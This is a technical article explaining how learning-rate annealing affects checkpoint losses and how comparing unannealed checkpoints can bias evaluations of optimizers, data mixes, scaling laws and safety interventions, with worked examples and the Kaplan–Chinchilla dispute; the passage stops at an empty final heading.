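# Unannealed Checkpoints and the Fair Comparison of Training Interventions, Including Safety Interventions

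## Learning-rate schedules and what they do to a checkpoint

An unannealed checkpoint is a copy of a neural network's weights saved while the network was still training at a high learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards zero at the end of a run, a phase called annealing (also called decay or cooldown). Annealing tends to improve the model's scores, often sharply. Researchers who compare training procedures, such as a new optimizer, a new mix of data or a method meant to make models safer, can therefore mistake a difference in annealing for a difference between the procedures.

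LLM-jp-4, a family of openly developed Japanese language models, provides a clean case. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, describe training an 8-billion-parameter model at a constant learning rate on trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At three points they copied the weights and trained the copy for another 100,000 steps, about 0.2 trillion tokens, while lowering its learning rate to zero. The first copy finished at 2.1 trillion tokens. By then the original, still at full rate, had processed just as much text from the same mixture, so the two models differed in little except the learning rate of the last tenth of training. The copy's benchmark scores had risen rapidly once its rate began to fall. The same happened with the copies that finished at 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and again near the end of pretraining, where the jump was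 especially large on school mathematics problems. (Before-and-after pairs are not always this clean. In *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) the developers also changed the training data when annealing began, so their before-and-after scores mix two causes.)

Annealing improves some models more than others, so it can change how they rank in a comparison. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports pretraining runs with different peak learning rates and batch sizes (the amount of text the model processes in one step). Before annealing, a run with a peak rate of 0.0008 ranked first, and a run with a peak rate of 0.003 and the same batch size ranked eighth. At the final checkpoint, the 0.003 run ranked first and the 0.0008 run ranked last.

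### Terms

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

At each step, the training program draws a batch of text, computes the gradient (the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest) and moves the weights the opposite way by an amount proportional to the learning rate. This is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because each batch is a random sample, so its gradient only estimates the true one. Most language-model developers use AdamW, a variant that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients.

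A run's training tokens are all the tokens the model has processed. The schedule is the planned course of the learning rate over the run, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run. A checkpoint's schedule state is its position in the schedule, especially whether it has been annealed. An annealed endpoint is the final checkpoint of a run whose schedule was planned to end there. The annealing gain is the loss just before annealing minus the loss after it. The arms are the procedures being compared, such as a baseline and a new method.

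### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay

Two schedules dominate. Both begin with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak. Write r_peak for the peak rate, W for the last warmup step and T for the planned final step. In the form given by Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, the warmup is

r(t) = r_peak · t/W, for t ≤ W

and the cosine schedule then follows half a cosine wave down to zero:

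r(t) = r_peak · ½ · [1 + cos(π·(t − W)/(T − W))], for W < t ≤ T

Warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, holds the rate at its peak until some step C and only then anneals:

r(t) = r_peak, for W < t ≤ C

r(t) = r_peak · [1 − (t − C)/(T − C)], for C < t ≤ T

Developers choose both the length of the annealing phase and the shape of the decay, which need not be linear. Many cosine runs end at a tenth of the peak learning rate instead of at zero.

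Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate at every step after warmup depends on the planned final step, T. Ignoring warmup, the rate at step 50,000 is zero in a run planned for 50,000 steps, half its peak in a run planned for 100,000, and 85% of its peak in a run planned for 200,000. All three models have processed the same amount of text at that step, but only the first is an annealed endpoint.

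*ZEMA* (2026), a paper on a new optimizer, notes in its caveats that a reading taken partway through one of its runs is not what a shorter run would give. The runs follow a cosine schedule planned for 3.2 billion tokens, and the earliest reading discussed is at 0.4 billion, when the learning rate is still 96% of its peak by the cosine formula. The paper adds that this does not affect the comparison between its two arms, because both share the schedule. However, a shared schedule does not guarantee that a ranking will hold after annealing. The ArchSpace runs were also all at the same stage when they were ranked before annealing, and that ranking did not hold.

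A checkpoint taken partway through a cosine schedule is well known to have a higher loss than one from a run whose schedule ends at that step. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, trained a 36-million-parameter model for four different lengths and tried cosines of several periods at each. The lowest loss always came from the cosine whose period equalled the length of the run. Hägele and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, found the same. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, tuned a separate cosine run for each of many lengths and joined the final losses into a curve they call the cosine envelope. Checkpoints from the middle of one long cosine run had losses well above this curve.

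WSD, which Hu and colleagues named, avoids most of this. T does not enter the formula until step C, so the constant-rate part can continue indefinitely. This part forms a trunk, and a short annealing run started from any of its checkpoints is a branch. (The three LLM-jp-4 copies were branches.) One trunk can supply annealed endpoints at many lengths, whereas cosine needs a new run from scratch for each length. However, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Straight to Zero* that the best constant rate still depends on how long the run will last.

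In a WSD run, the loss stays high and falls slowly for most of training, then drops steeply once annealing begins, often to the level of a well-tuned cosine run or below. This looks odd at first because the loss falls faster when the steps get smaller.

### Why annealing lowers the loss

The effect already appears in a model with a single weight x and a bowl-shaped loss:

L(x) = h·x²/2

Here h is the curvature, a measure of how steep the bowl is. The true gradient at x is h·x. Stochastic gradient descent works with h·x plus noise, where the noise averages zero and has variance s². With learning rate r, one step gives

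x_new = x − r·(h·x + noise) = (1 − r·h)·x − r·noise

The first part pulls x towards the minimum at zero. The second part kicks it away again. To find where the two balance, square both sides and take averages. The noise is independent of x, so the cross term vanishes, and the average V of x² follows

V_new = (1 − r·h)²·V + r²·s²

V stops changing when V_new equals V, which happens at V = r·s²/(h·(2 − r·h)). The average loss above the minimum is h·V/2, so

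steady excess loss = r·s²/(2·(2 − r·h))

or about r·s²/4 when r·h is small. (If r·h exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and x runs off to infinity.)

With h = 1, s = 2 and a learning rate of r = 0.1, the excess loss is 0.105, and further training at that rate, however long, does not reduce it. If the rate is cut to 0.01, the excess settles at 0.010. Only a lower rate or less noise reduces this part of the loss.

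When r·h is small, the excess loss in each direction is about r·s²/4, which doesn't depend on the curvature h. Steep and gentle directions with the same noise therefore have the same excess, and the network's total is the sum over all directions. The time needed to settle does depend on curvature. It is roughly 1/(2·r·h) steps, which grows as r shrinks, so a run that cuts its learning rate too abruptly has too few useful steps left to remove the excess.

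### The river valley

Judging by the bowl alone, the best policy would be to train at a low rate throughout. A second weight y, along which the loss slopes gently and steadily downhill, changes the answer:

L(x, y) = h·x²/2 − g·y

Each step moves y by r·g and so lowers the loss by r·g². Over a whole run, these reductions add up to g² times the sum of all the learning rates used. Keeping the rate high for a long time therefore makes more progress along y, while the excess in x depends almost entirely on the rate at the end.

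Let g = 0.01, with h = 1 and s = 2 as before. One run trains at a learning rate of 0.1 and another at 0.02. Both hold their rate for 8,000 steps, then lower it linearly to zero over the next 2,000. Both start at x = y = 0, where the loss is zero.

| | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 8,000: progress along y | −0.080 | −0.016 |
| Step 8,000: noise in x | +0.105 | +0.020 |
| **Loss before annealing** | **+0.025** | **+0.004** |
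| Step 10,000: progress along y | −0.090 | −0.018 |
| Step 10,000: noise left in x | +0.006 | +0.003 |
| **Loss after annealing** | **−0.084** | **−0.015** |

Before annealing, the slow run's loss is lower by 0.021. The fast run has gone five times as far along y, but noise hides that progress by raising its loss above where it started. Annealing lowers the fast run's loss by 0.109 and the slow run's by 0.019, which puts the fast run ahead by 0.069. Anyone who assumed that annealing would help both runs equally would have picked the wrong one.

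Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, conjecture that the loss of a real language model has this shape on a vast scale. They call it a river valley: steep hillsides in most directions, with a river running gently downhill along the bottom. During the constant-rate phase the weights bounce between the hillsides while drifting quickly downstream. Annealing damps the bouncing and the weights sink towards the river, which brings the distance already covered into view. Under a list of assumptions they prove the two halves of the picture, namely that progress along the river follows the sum of the learning rates and that the extra loss from noise is proportional to the current one. (Their theorem puts the noise at r·s²/2 per steep direction, twice the value derived above for a quadratic. The dependence on r is the same.)

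They also suggest that the valley arises because some tokens are far more predictable than others. They build a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. They show that the steepness of the loss around a city's best solution equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. The steepness is about 0.02 for a city where 99% of people are called Ken and 1% have another name, and 0.5, about 25 times as steep, for a city split evenly between two names. In this toy language, the near-certain facts form the river, and the model learns them during the constant-rate phase. The ambiguous choices form the hillsides, and the model's predictions of them improve most during annealing.

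### How well the picture fits real networks

Some of the evidence is direct. Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model and measured the loss along straight lines between pairs of its checkpoints. The loss dipped and rose again between two checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, like the cross-section of a valley, but fell smoothly between the start and end of annealing. Belloni and colleagues got the same two profiles from a 160-million-parameter language model. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) mapped the loss around a 210-million-parameter model in two dimensions and found a valley at the start of annealing that had closed into a basin by the end. Hu and colleagues noticed that the weights of a 2.4-billion-parameter model moved a great deal before annealing while the loss barely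 fell, and moved less during annealing while the loss fell faster. Work summarised in *AMUSE* (2026) is consistent with these results. The loss stopped falling when researchers restricted training updates to the steepest directions, but training still worked when they restricted updates to the remaining, flatter ones.

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best quantitative test so far of whether the gain from annealing comes mostly from reducing noise. The team trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters over a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and recorded the loss before and after annealing. If noise reduction is the main cause, the gain should be larger at high learning rates and at small batch sizes, where each gradient averages over less text, and in general it was. The best learning rate was also up to about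 four times higher after annealing than before, when the lowest rate tested was always best. An earlier paper by von Rütte and colleagues had argued that annealing leaves the best settings largely unchanged and affects only the final loss. The OpenEuroLLM results contradict that fairly plainly, though they cover only dense language models and one way of annealing.

It also found that, with everything else fixed, the gain tended to grow as training went on. The toy model does not predict this, because r·s²/4 is constant once x has settled. One likely reason for the growth is that s² isn't constant. Bergsma and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the gradient noise increased during training.

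The claims about geometry are more doubtful than the claims about noise. Wen and colleagues' proofs assume a one-dimensional river, and the proofs that include noise also assume that the river is perfectly straight. They analyse plain stochastic gradient descent, while nearly everyone trains with AdamW. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) closes part of this gap by extending the theory to gradient descent with momentum. Wen and colleagues' explanation of the valley, based on predictable and unpredictable tokens, must also be incomplete, because Belloni and colleagues found the same valley profile in a small image-classification network that doesn't process tokens.

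A rival explanation does not require a valley. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard bound on the loss for convex problems, which have a single bowl and no separate valleys, to real schedules. The bound reproduces the WSD curve, including its sudden drop. Neural network losses are not convex, so the agreement could be a coincidence. However, Belloni and colleagues found that a weaker version of the convexity condition held at nearly every point along the path their models took, which makes coincidence less likely.

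Bergsma and colleagues describe the weights in AdamW training as a weighted average of all past updates. Lowering the learning rate spreads that average over more updates, so more of the noise cancels. If so, averaging the weights directly should provide much of the benefit of annealing, and Meterez and colleagues report that it does. In their models of 150 and 300 million parameters, a constant rate plus weight averaging closely tracked the cosine envelope. Hägele and colleagues used a different form of averaging and found a strong improvement, though a smaller one than from annealing. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues that the loss tracks an "effective" learning rate that can differ from the one written in the schedule.

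Dremov and colleagues write that the mechanisms behind the drop "remain poorly understood", which seems fair. Much of the disagreement doesn't have to be settled before comparing checkpoints, though. In the valley, convex bound and averaging accounts, a high learning rate sustains part of the loss and annealing removes it, and none of these accounts requires that part to be equal for two different arms.

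Annealing improves task scores less reliably than it improves loss. Hägele and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with two cosine schedules, one ending at a tenth of the peak learning rate and the other at zero. In their experiments, decaying further improved the loss, but the average benchmark score was slightly worse with decay to zero (45.88 against 46.26), and some benchmarks showed no jump during annealing.

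### Compute-optimal training and the data ratio

How long a model has trained also matters, and it should be judged relative to the model's size. A fixed compute budget can go into a larger model or more training tokens, and the compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find this split, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla.

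Their formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that no amount of scale removes and the other constants come from fitting the formula to real runs. Computation is roughly proportional to N·D. Minimising L with that product held fixed gives α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. The two exponents turn out to be nearly equal, and if they are exactly equal the best D/N is (B/A)^(1/α), the same at every budget. With an exponent of 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the values that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses as an illustration, that comes to 20 tokens per parameter.

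The data ratio is a run's training tokens divided by this compute-optimal amount. For a model with 1 billion parameters, 1× is 20 billion tokens and 8× is 160 billion. Chinchilla was trained at 1×, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Developers who expect heavy use of a model train far beyond 1×, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, or 95×, and the three LLM-jp-4 branches finished at roughly 12×, 24× and 37×.

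Twenty tokens per parameter is more a convention than a constant. Hu and colleagues derived a much higher optimal ratio from their WSD runs, and Ajroldi and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula fits badly when the model is very small or very large for its data. The ratio still works well enough as a unit for measuring how far a run has gone.

The learning-rate schedule can affect loss more than a large difference in training tokens per parameter. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter, lowering the learning rate to zero, and another of the same size on 200 tokens per parameter, lowering the rate only to a tenth of its peak. The model trained on less data had the lower loss and used 60% less computation.

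## How a comparison comes to mix schedule states

A checkpoint from the high-rate part of a run has an annealing gain in reserve: its loss would fall if somebody annealed it. An annealed endpoint has already had that gain. So when researchers subtract arm B's loss from arm A's, they get

measured gap = gap after annealing + (A's gain in reserve − B's gain in reserve)

A fair comparison needs the bracket to be zero, or at least small compared with the gap. A comparison can fail this condition in four ways, each of which leaves evidence in the published paper.

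### The baseline is mid-schedule when the new method finishes

The mixing usually starts when researchers give both arms the same number of steps, and therefore the same schedule, but compare them at equal time or equal compute. If the new method's steps take less time or compute, it finishes its schedule while the baseline is still partway through.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baseline run annealed over T thousand steps finishes with a loss of 2.60 + 2.4/√T. After the same number of steps on a longer cosine schedule, its loss is higher by 0.2 times the current learning rate as a fraction of the peak. Each baseline step takes one second, and a new method cuts this to half a second by skipping some of the network's layers. Both runs get a cosine schedule of 100,000 steps, and the new method finishes after 50,000 seconds with a loss of 2.96.

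At that moment the baseline is at step 50,000, with its learning rate at half the peak. Its loss is 2.60 + 2.4/√50 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 3.04, so the new method seems to be ahead by 0.08. The baseline reaches the new method's loss of 2.96 at about step 63,500, and the researchers report a speedup of 63,500/50,000, or 1.27×.

To correct this, they have to retrain the baseline on a 50,000-step schedule, where it finishes at 2.94 and beats the new method. The numerator of the speedup should also change to the length of the shortest annealed baseline run that reaches 2.96. Solving 2.4/√T = 0.36 gives 44,400 steps.

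| Invented example | Baseline read from its 100,000-step run | Baseline annealed at the point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline loss at 50,000 seconds | 3.04 | 2.94 |
| New method's loss at 50,000 seconds | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| Baseline time to reach 2.96 | 63,500 seconds | 44,400 seconds |
| **Speedup** | **1.27×** | **0.89×** |

The new method is actually slower than the baseline. Speedup measurements are especially prone to this error because the obvious way to find when the baseline reached a given loss is to read it off an existing loss curve, where almost every point is partway through the learning-rate schedule.

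Real schedules don't have to be off by a factor of two for this to matter. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tried cosine schedules up to five times longer than the training they measured, and the loss was clearly worse once the schedule overshot by more than 25%. (*No Train No Gain*, which the section on optimizers covers, found published efficiency gains that vanished against a fully annealed baseline.)

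The error can also bias a comparison against the new method. The most direct implementation of the optimizer *ZEMA* takes 1.59 times as long per step as AdamW. If its developers had stopped both runs when AdamW finished, ZEMA would have completed 63% of its steps, and its learning rate would still have been about a third of the peak. They instead compared the two at equal tokens, which avoids the problem.

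A comparison may mix schedule states if, on a plot of loss against hours or compute, the baseline's curve continues past the end of the new method's curve and drops there. If there is no plot, equal step counts with unequal training times should raise the same suspicion.

### Both arms stop at the same midpoint

If both arms follow the same schedule and are compared at the same step, neither has the lower learning rate. ZEMA's developers rely on this kind of comparison in the caveat mentioned earlier. However, the arm that leads at that step may not lead at the end of training, and the developers' own results give reason for caution.

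They trained a 9-million-parameter model on short stories for 3.2 billion tokens, with AdamW and ZEMA on a shared schedule and three random seeds for each. With the larger of two batch sizes, AdamW was ahead by 0.23 perplexity after 0.1 billion tokens, and the two were level at about 0.4 billion. Halfway through, at 1.6 billion, ZEMA led by 0.032 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.046), which would have been a small but statistically solid win if the comparison had stopped there. By the end the lead had shrunk to 0.011, with an interval that included zero. A second experiment used a 160-million-parameter model trained on web text, again with a shared schedule. ZEMA started behind and overtook AdamW as before, but its midpoint lead of about 0.6 lasted to the end.

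These runs can't show that annealing closed the gap in the small model, because the model was also training on more text over the same period. Separating the two effects would require a short annealing run for each arm, starting from the checkpoints at 1.6 billion tokens.

A shared schedule gives both arms the same learning rate, but the gain in reserve depends on more than that. In the bowl model, the excess loss of about r·s²/4 also depends on the gradient noise, s². Changing the data or the batch size changes s². Changing the optimizer changes what r means, since each optimizer multiplies the learning rate by an update of its own, and the same rate can produce steps of quite different sizes. The two gains in reserve will therefore usually differ somewhat. A large midpoint lead can absorb the difference and a lead of 0.01 may well not. (The next section looks at how often rankings actually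 flip.)

The clearest sign in a paper is a results table that lists fewer steps or tokens than the schedule in the training details. Another is a loss curve without a final drop. A statement that all arms used identical schedules is little reassurance unless the researchers also report the learning rate at the time of measurement.

### One long run stands in for many short ones

Researchers often want to know how a method performs at several training lengths. A separate run for each length takes a lot of compute, so they may instead do one long run and score its intermediate checkpoints.

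With a cosine schedule, the resulting curve is too high everywhere except at the end. In the invented example, the baseline's loss falls by 0.20 between step 50,000 and step 100,000 of its long run. But the annealed endpoints at those two lengths differ by only 0.10, so half of the apparent benefit of longer training comes from the schedule. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) likewise notes that a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and data, is biased when researchers fit it to final losses and apply it to intermediate steps, because the learning rate has not yet decayed enough.

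ZEMA's small model seems to provide an example. In the long training run with the smaller batch size, AdamW's perplexity was 7.26 after 0.1 billion tokens. In a separate comparison that lasted 2,000 steps, or 0.065 billion tokens, AdamW reached 6.26 at the same peak learning rate. The long run took between 0.4 and 0.8 billion tokens to reach that perplexity. The most likely explanation is that the short run had annealed on its own schedule.

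#### The two compute-optimal scaling laws

The most famous example is the dispute over the compute-optimal split between model size and training tokens. Both sides describe the best model size N as a power of the compute budget C, N ∝ C^a, but disagree about the exponent a.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. By default, they gave every model the same schedule, with a warmup of 3,000 steps and then a cosine decay to zero at step 250,000, or about 131 billion tokens. They fitted a formula for loss as a function of model size and training time to every step after warmup, so each run supplied data for many training lengths. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power a = 0.73, so with ten times the compute, one should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times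 as much text. This law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, and developers trained most of the largest models of the period on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

Kaplan and colleagues tried a range of learning rate schedules on a 3-million-parameter model. They judged the choice "mostly irrelevant", provided that the summed learning rate was large enough and the schedule included a warmup and a final decay. They left decay to zero out of this test because it "tends to give a fixed improvement close to the end of training". If that improvement were really fixed, the bracketed term in the formula above would be zero, and unannealed readings would rank models correctly.

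Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent a at about 0.5, which means that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed much of the difference from Kaplan's estimate to the schedule, and also noted that Kaplan's models were mostly much smaller than theirs. The loss measured early in a 131-billion-token cosine schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to stop at that point, so short runs look worse than they are. The best runs at small budgets are short, so this error makes the best length at those budgets appear too long. The best length then appears to grow too slowly as the budget rises, model size appears to grow too fast, and the estimate of a is too high.

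Their own experiments avoided this. In one analysis, they trained each model size with four cosine schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16, and took the lowest loss from any run at each compute budget. All the selected points fell in the last 15% of a run. Their test model, Chinchilla, had the same compute budget as DeepMind's Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tasks, although Gopher was four times larger.

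This result was good evidence that the new law was better, but it did not explain why the old one was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best model size.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested exactly that. Using more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two datasets, they reproduced Kaplan's procedure and then corrected it piece by piece. (Their starting point is Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88. The published 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size.)

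| Procedure | a, RefinedWeb data | a, OpenWebText2 data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Also count the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also match the cosine decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer for each model size, with a constant rate in place of the decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Matching the decay to the run's length moved the exponent by only 0.03. The last row is even stronger evidence against Hoffmann's explanation, because it reproduces their exponent with no decay. Excluding the decay row, the total change on RefinedWeb is 0.338, and each of the three other corrections accounts for roughly a third of it.

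Kaplan and colleagues left out of their compute estimates the last layer, which converts the network's internal state into a probability for each possible token. Omitting it hardly matters for a large model but ignores about 90% of the computation in the smallest ones. Their warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some of the small models should have trained in total. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters. A fixed batch of about half a million tokens also left small models with only a few hundred steps at their best training length, which was probably too few.

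The decay mattered so little because the best training lengths in these experiments were all below 10 billion tokens, where a 131-billion-token cosine has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Kaplan's procedure therefore compared models that nearly all had their full annealing gain still to come. If models of different sizes have similar gains at the same budget, the gains cancel and the best size does not change.

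Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used Hoffmann's fitted loss formula, which has no schedule term, to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range, counting parameters as Kaplan had. The exponent was close to 0.73, so parameter counting and small models were enough to produce the discrepancy without any error from annealing.

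One could still defend Hoffmann and colleagues on a technicality, because warmup is part of the schedule and some of Kaplan's measurements did come from a bad point in it, though at the beginning rather than the end. Porian and colleagues consider this interpretation but think Hoffmann's team probably didn't mean it, because Hoffmann's supporting experiment varied only the decay.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still gives the old explanation, attributing Kaplan's result to early, non-converged training. Kaplan's raw data is not public, so outsiders cannot use the original numbers to settle the matter. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses 238 data points from Porian's reproduction as a stand-in, leaving out the points from other schedules to avoid mixing schedules in one fit.

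The standard cautionary tale is therefore a good example of unannealed readings giving the wrong loss, but a poor example of them giving the wrong ranking. Porian and colleagues found that cosine decay lowered the loss substantially, and by more as compute grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* that a constant learning rate is enough to find the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but that estimating how well the model will perform takes a cooldown. Porian's models were, however, much smaller than Hoffmann's largest. A result about model sizes also does not automatically carry over to optimizers or data, where the gains still to come from annealing may differ more.

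Readers can spot this form in a paper by counting the runs. If a scaling curve has thirty points and the researchers trained five models on one schedule length, most of the points are mid-schedule checkpoints. The shortcut is understandable because Porian's experiments with a separate cosine schedule for each length used about twice as much compute as those with a fixed schedule.

### The intervention includes its own annealing

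Sometimes the schedule difference is part of the method. Suppose a team takes a checkpoint from a constant-rate run, trains it further on filtered text while lowering the learning rate to zero, and reports its improvement over the starting checkpoint. That improvement combines the effects of the filtered text, the extra training and the annealing. The Shopify developers' before-and-after scores, mentioned in the previous section, have this problem. The proper baseline is the same checkpoint annealed on the original text for the same number of tokens.

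Raising the learning rate again causes a similar problem. If the team starts from an annealed endpoint, raises the rate and anneals again, the treated arm gets a second round of high-rate training that the baseline never had. If they raise the rate and stop without annealing, the treated arm looks worse than it should. In the bowl model with the earlier settings, raising the rate from near zero to 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the loss, whatever the new data contains. A team testing a safety intervention could easily attribute that increase to the intervention.

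The giveaway is a training stage that appears in the description of the method and not in that of the baseline, under a name such as "continued pretraining", "cooldown" or "rewarming". Weight averaging is easier to miss because it leaves no mark on the learning rate. A common version keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it at every step:

new average = (1 − τ) · old average + τ · current weights

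where τ is a small number. Since Meterez and colleagues found that a constant rate with averaging comes close to separately tuned cosine runs, an arm scored on averaged weights has already had much of its annealing gain, even if its learning rate never fell. If the other arm is scored on its raw weights at the same constant rate, a plot of the two schedules will show identical flat lines and the comparison will still be unfair.

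## Testing whether a ranking will survive annealing

Let L_A and L_B be the losses of arms A and B before annealing, and G_A and G_B their annealing gains. After annealing, A's loss is L_A − G_A and B's is L_B − G_B. Rearranging gives the exact condition for A to finish ahead:

A beats B after annealing if and only if L_A − L_B < G_A − G_B

Suppose A's loss before annealing is 2.90 and B's is 2.93, so the left side is −0.03. If annealing lowers A's loss by 0.08 and B's by 0.14, the right side is −0.06. The condition fails and the ranking flips, with A finishing at 2.82 and B at 2.79.

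The trailing arm overtakes the leader only if its gain from annealing exceeds the leader's by more than the lead. Researchers who want to rank unannealed checkpoints therefore need to know how much this gain varies between arms.

### Do all arms gain equally?

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, argue that they do, near enough. Diffusion language models learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. The team's 510 main runs kept the learning rate constant after warmup, so each run supplied a loss for every training length. To justify this, they tested annealing on models of 25 and 85 million parameters, lowering the rate to zero over the last 20% of training. With the number of tokens fixed, they tried a range of learning rates at several batch sizes, with and without annealing, and the best values barely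 moved. They also looked at annealed losses at several points along a single run. These traced a curve of the same shape as the unannealed one, slightly lower.

Annealing improved the loss by 2.45%, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.138%. If every arm improved by the same percentage, unannealed rankings would always be right, because multiplying every loss by 0.9755 never changes their order. In the example above, A would improve by 0.0711 and B by 0.0718, so the lead of 0.03 would barely shrink. But the confidence interval describes the average improvement, and individual arms can differ by more. At a loss of 3, an arm that improved by 2.7% would gain an extra 0.0075, enough to decide many published comparisons.

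The team reports that the same factor holds for their runs with 3 and 10 billion parameters. That evidence is weaker, because they annealed those runs and had to estimate the unannealed losses by extrapolating from earlier steps.

In the OpenEuroLLM study, Ajroldi and colleagues found otherwise for ordinary next-token models. They trained models of six sizes, up to 1.7 billion parameters, with AdamW. They used five learning rates from 0.00025 to 0.004 and batches of 16 to 1,024 sequences, but did not run every combination. They annealed over the last 20% of each token budget, with budgets ranging from 6 billion to 300 billion tokens. They defined the gain from annealing as the constant-rate run's loss minus the annealed run's loss at the same token count, so it excludes any benefit from training on more text.

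At the same settings, larger models also consistently gained more from annealing than smaller ones. The best learning rate rose roughly fourfold after annealing, but the true shift may be larger, because the best rate before annealing was always the lowest one tested. Smaller batches often did better after annealing too.

A small extension of the river-valley model shows how a fourfold shift can arise. Progress along a real river slows down as training goes on, so replace the steady slope with a term that shrinks as the learning rates add up. After T steps at a constant rate r, the loss above its minimum is then

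L = a/(r·T)^p + n·r

where n·r is the noise and a, p and n are constants. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

best r = (p·a/(n·T^p))^(1/(p+1))

If annealing leaves only a fraction f of the noise, n becomes f·n and the best rate rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(p+1)). With p = 1, an anneal that removes fifteen sixteenths of the noise makes the best rate four times higher. (This ignores the slightly smaller sum of learning rates in the annealed run.)

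In this formula the shift is the same at every training length. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a more worrying result for a simplified network. On hard tasks, the best constant rate falls as runs get longer, while the best starting rate for an annealed run stays about the same, so the gap between them grows. On easy tasks, both rates fall. Experiments with deep networks produced both patterns.

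Researchers who choose each arm's learning rate by its unannealed loss will also tend to choose rates that are too low. An intervention whose main benefit is making higher rates usable will then look useless, because nobody tests it at the rates where it helps.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in many settings, and some of these differences, such as training length, are poor explanations. The diffusion runs were mostly shorter, but Ajroldi and colleagues saw the best rate shift across their token budgets, which start at 6 billion.

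The range of learning rates is a somewhat more plausible explanation. In their main runs, von Rütte and colleagues tried only two or three rates for each batch size, at most a factor of four apart, compared with a factor of sixteen in the OpenEuroLLM grid. A gain that depends on the learning rate is harder to see over a narrow range. However, their annealing test was a separate sweep, so the narrow range in the main runs can't be the full explanation.

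Model size may have mattered in only one study because the teams set their learning rates differently. The diffusion team used CompleteP, which rescales learning rates with a network's width and depth so that one setting suits every size. Ajroldi and colleagues used the same rates for all sizes, but the best rate fell as the models grew. A given rate was therefore relatively high for a large model, which would increase that model's gain.

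Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, could be the most important difference. AdamW normally includes it, but the diffusion team switched it off. Without it, weights tend to grow during training. These networks also rescale their internal signals, so for many weights only the direction of the weight vector matters, and a step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. The effective learning rate therefore falls even though the schedule is flat. This partly anneals the run, so it has less to gain from annealing later. High learning rates make the weights grow faster, so they would also lose much of their disadvantage before annealing.

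Neither team tested this explanation, but a third study fits it. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, also trained without weight decay. Their best unannealed models had peak learning rates of 0.004 to 0.005, compared with 0.00025 for the best unannealed OpenEuroLLM models. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies also differ in data and warmup length. For next-token models trained with ordinary AdamW, the OpenEuroLLM result is more relevant, and assuming equal gains is unsafe.

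### Cases where the order held

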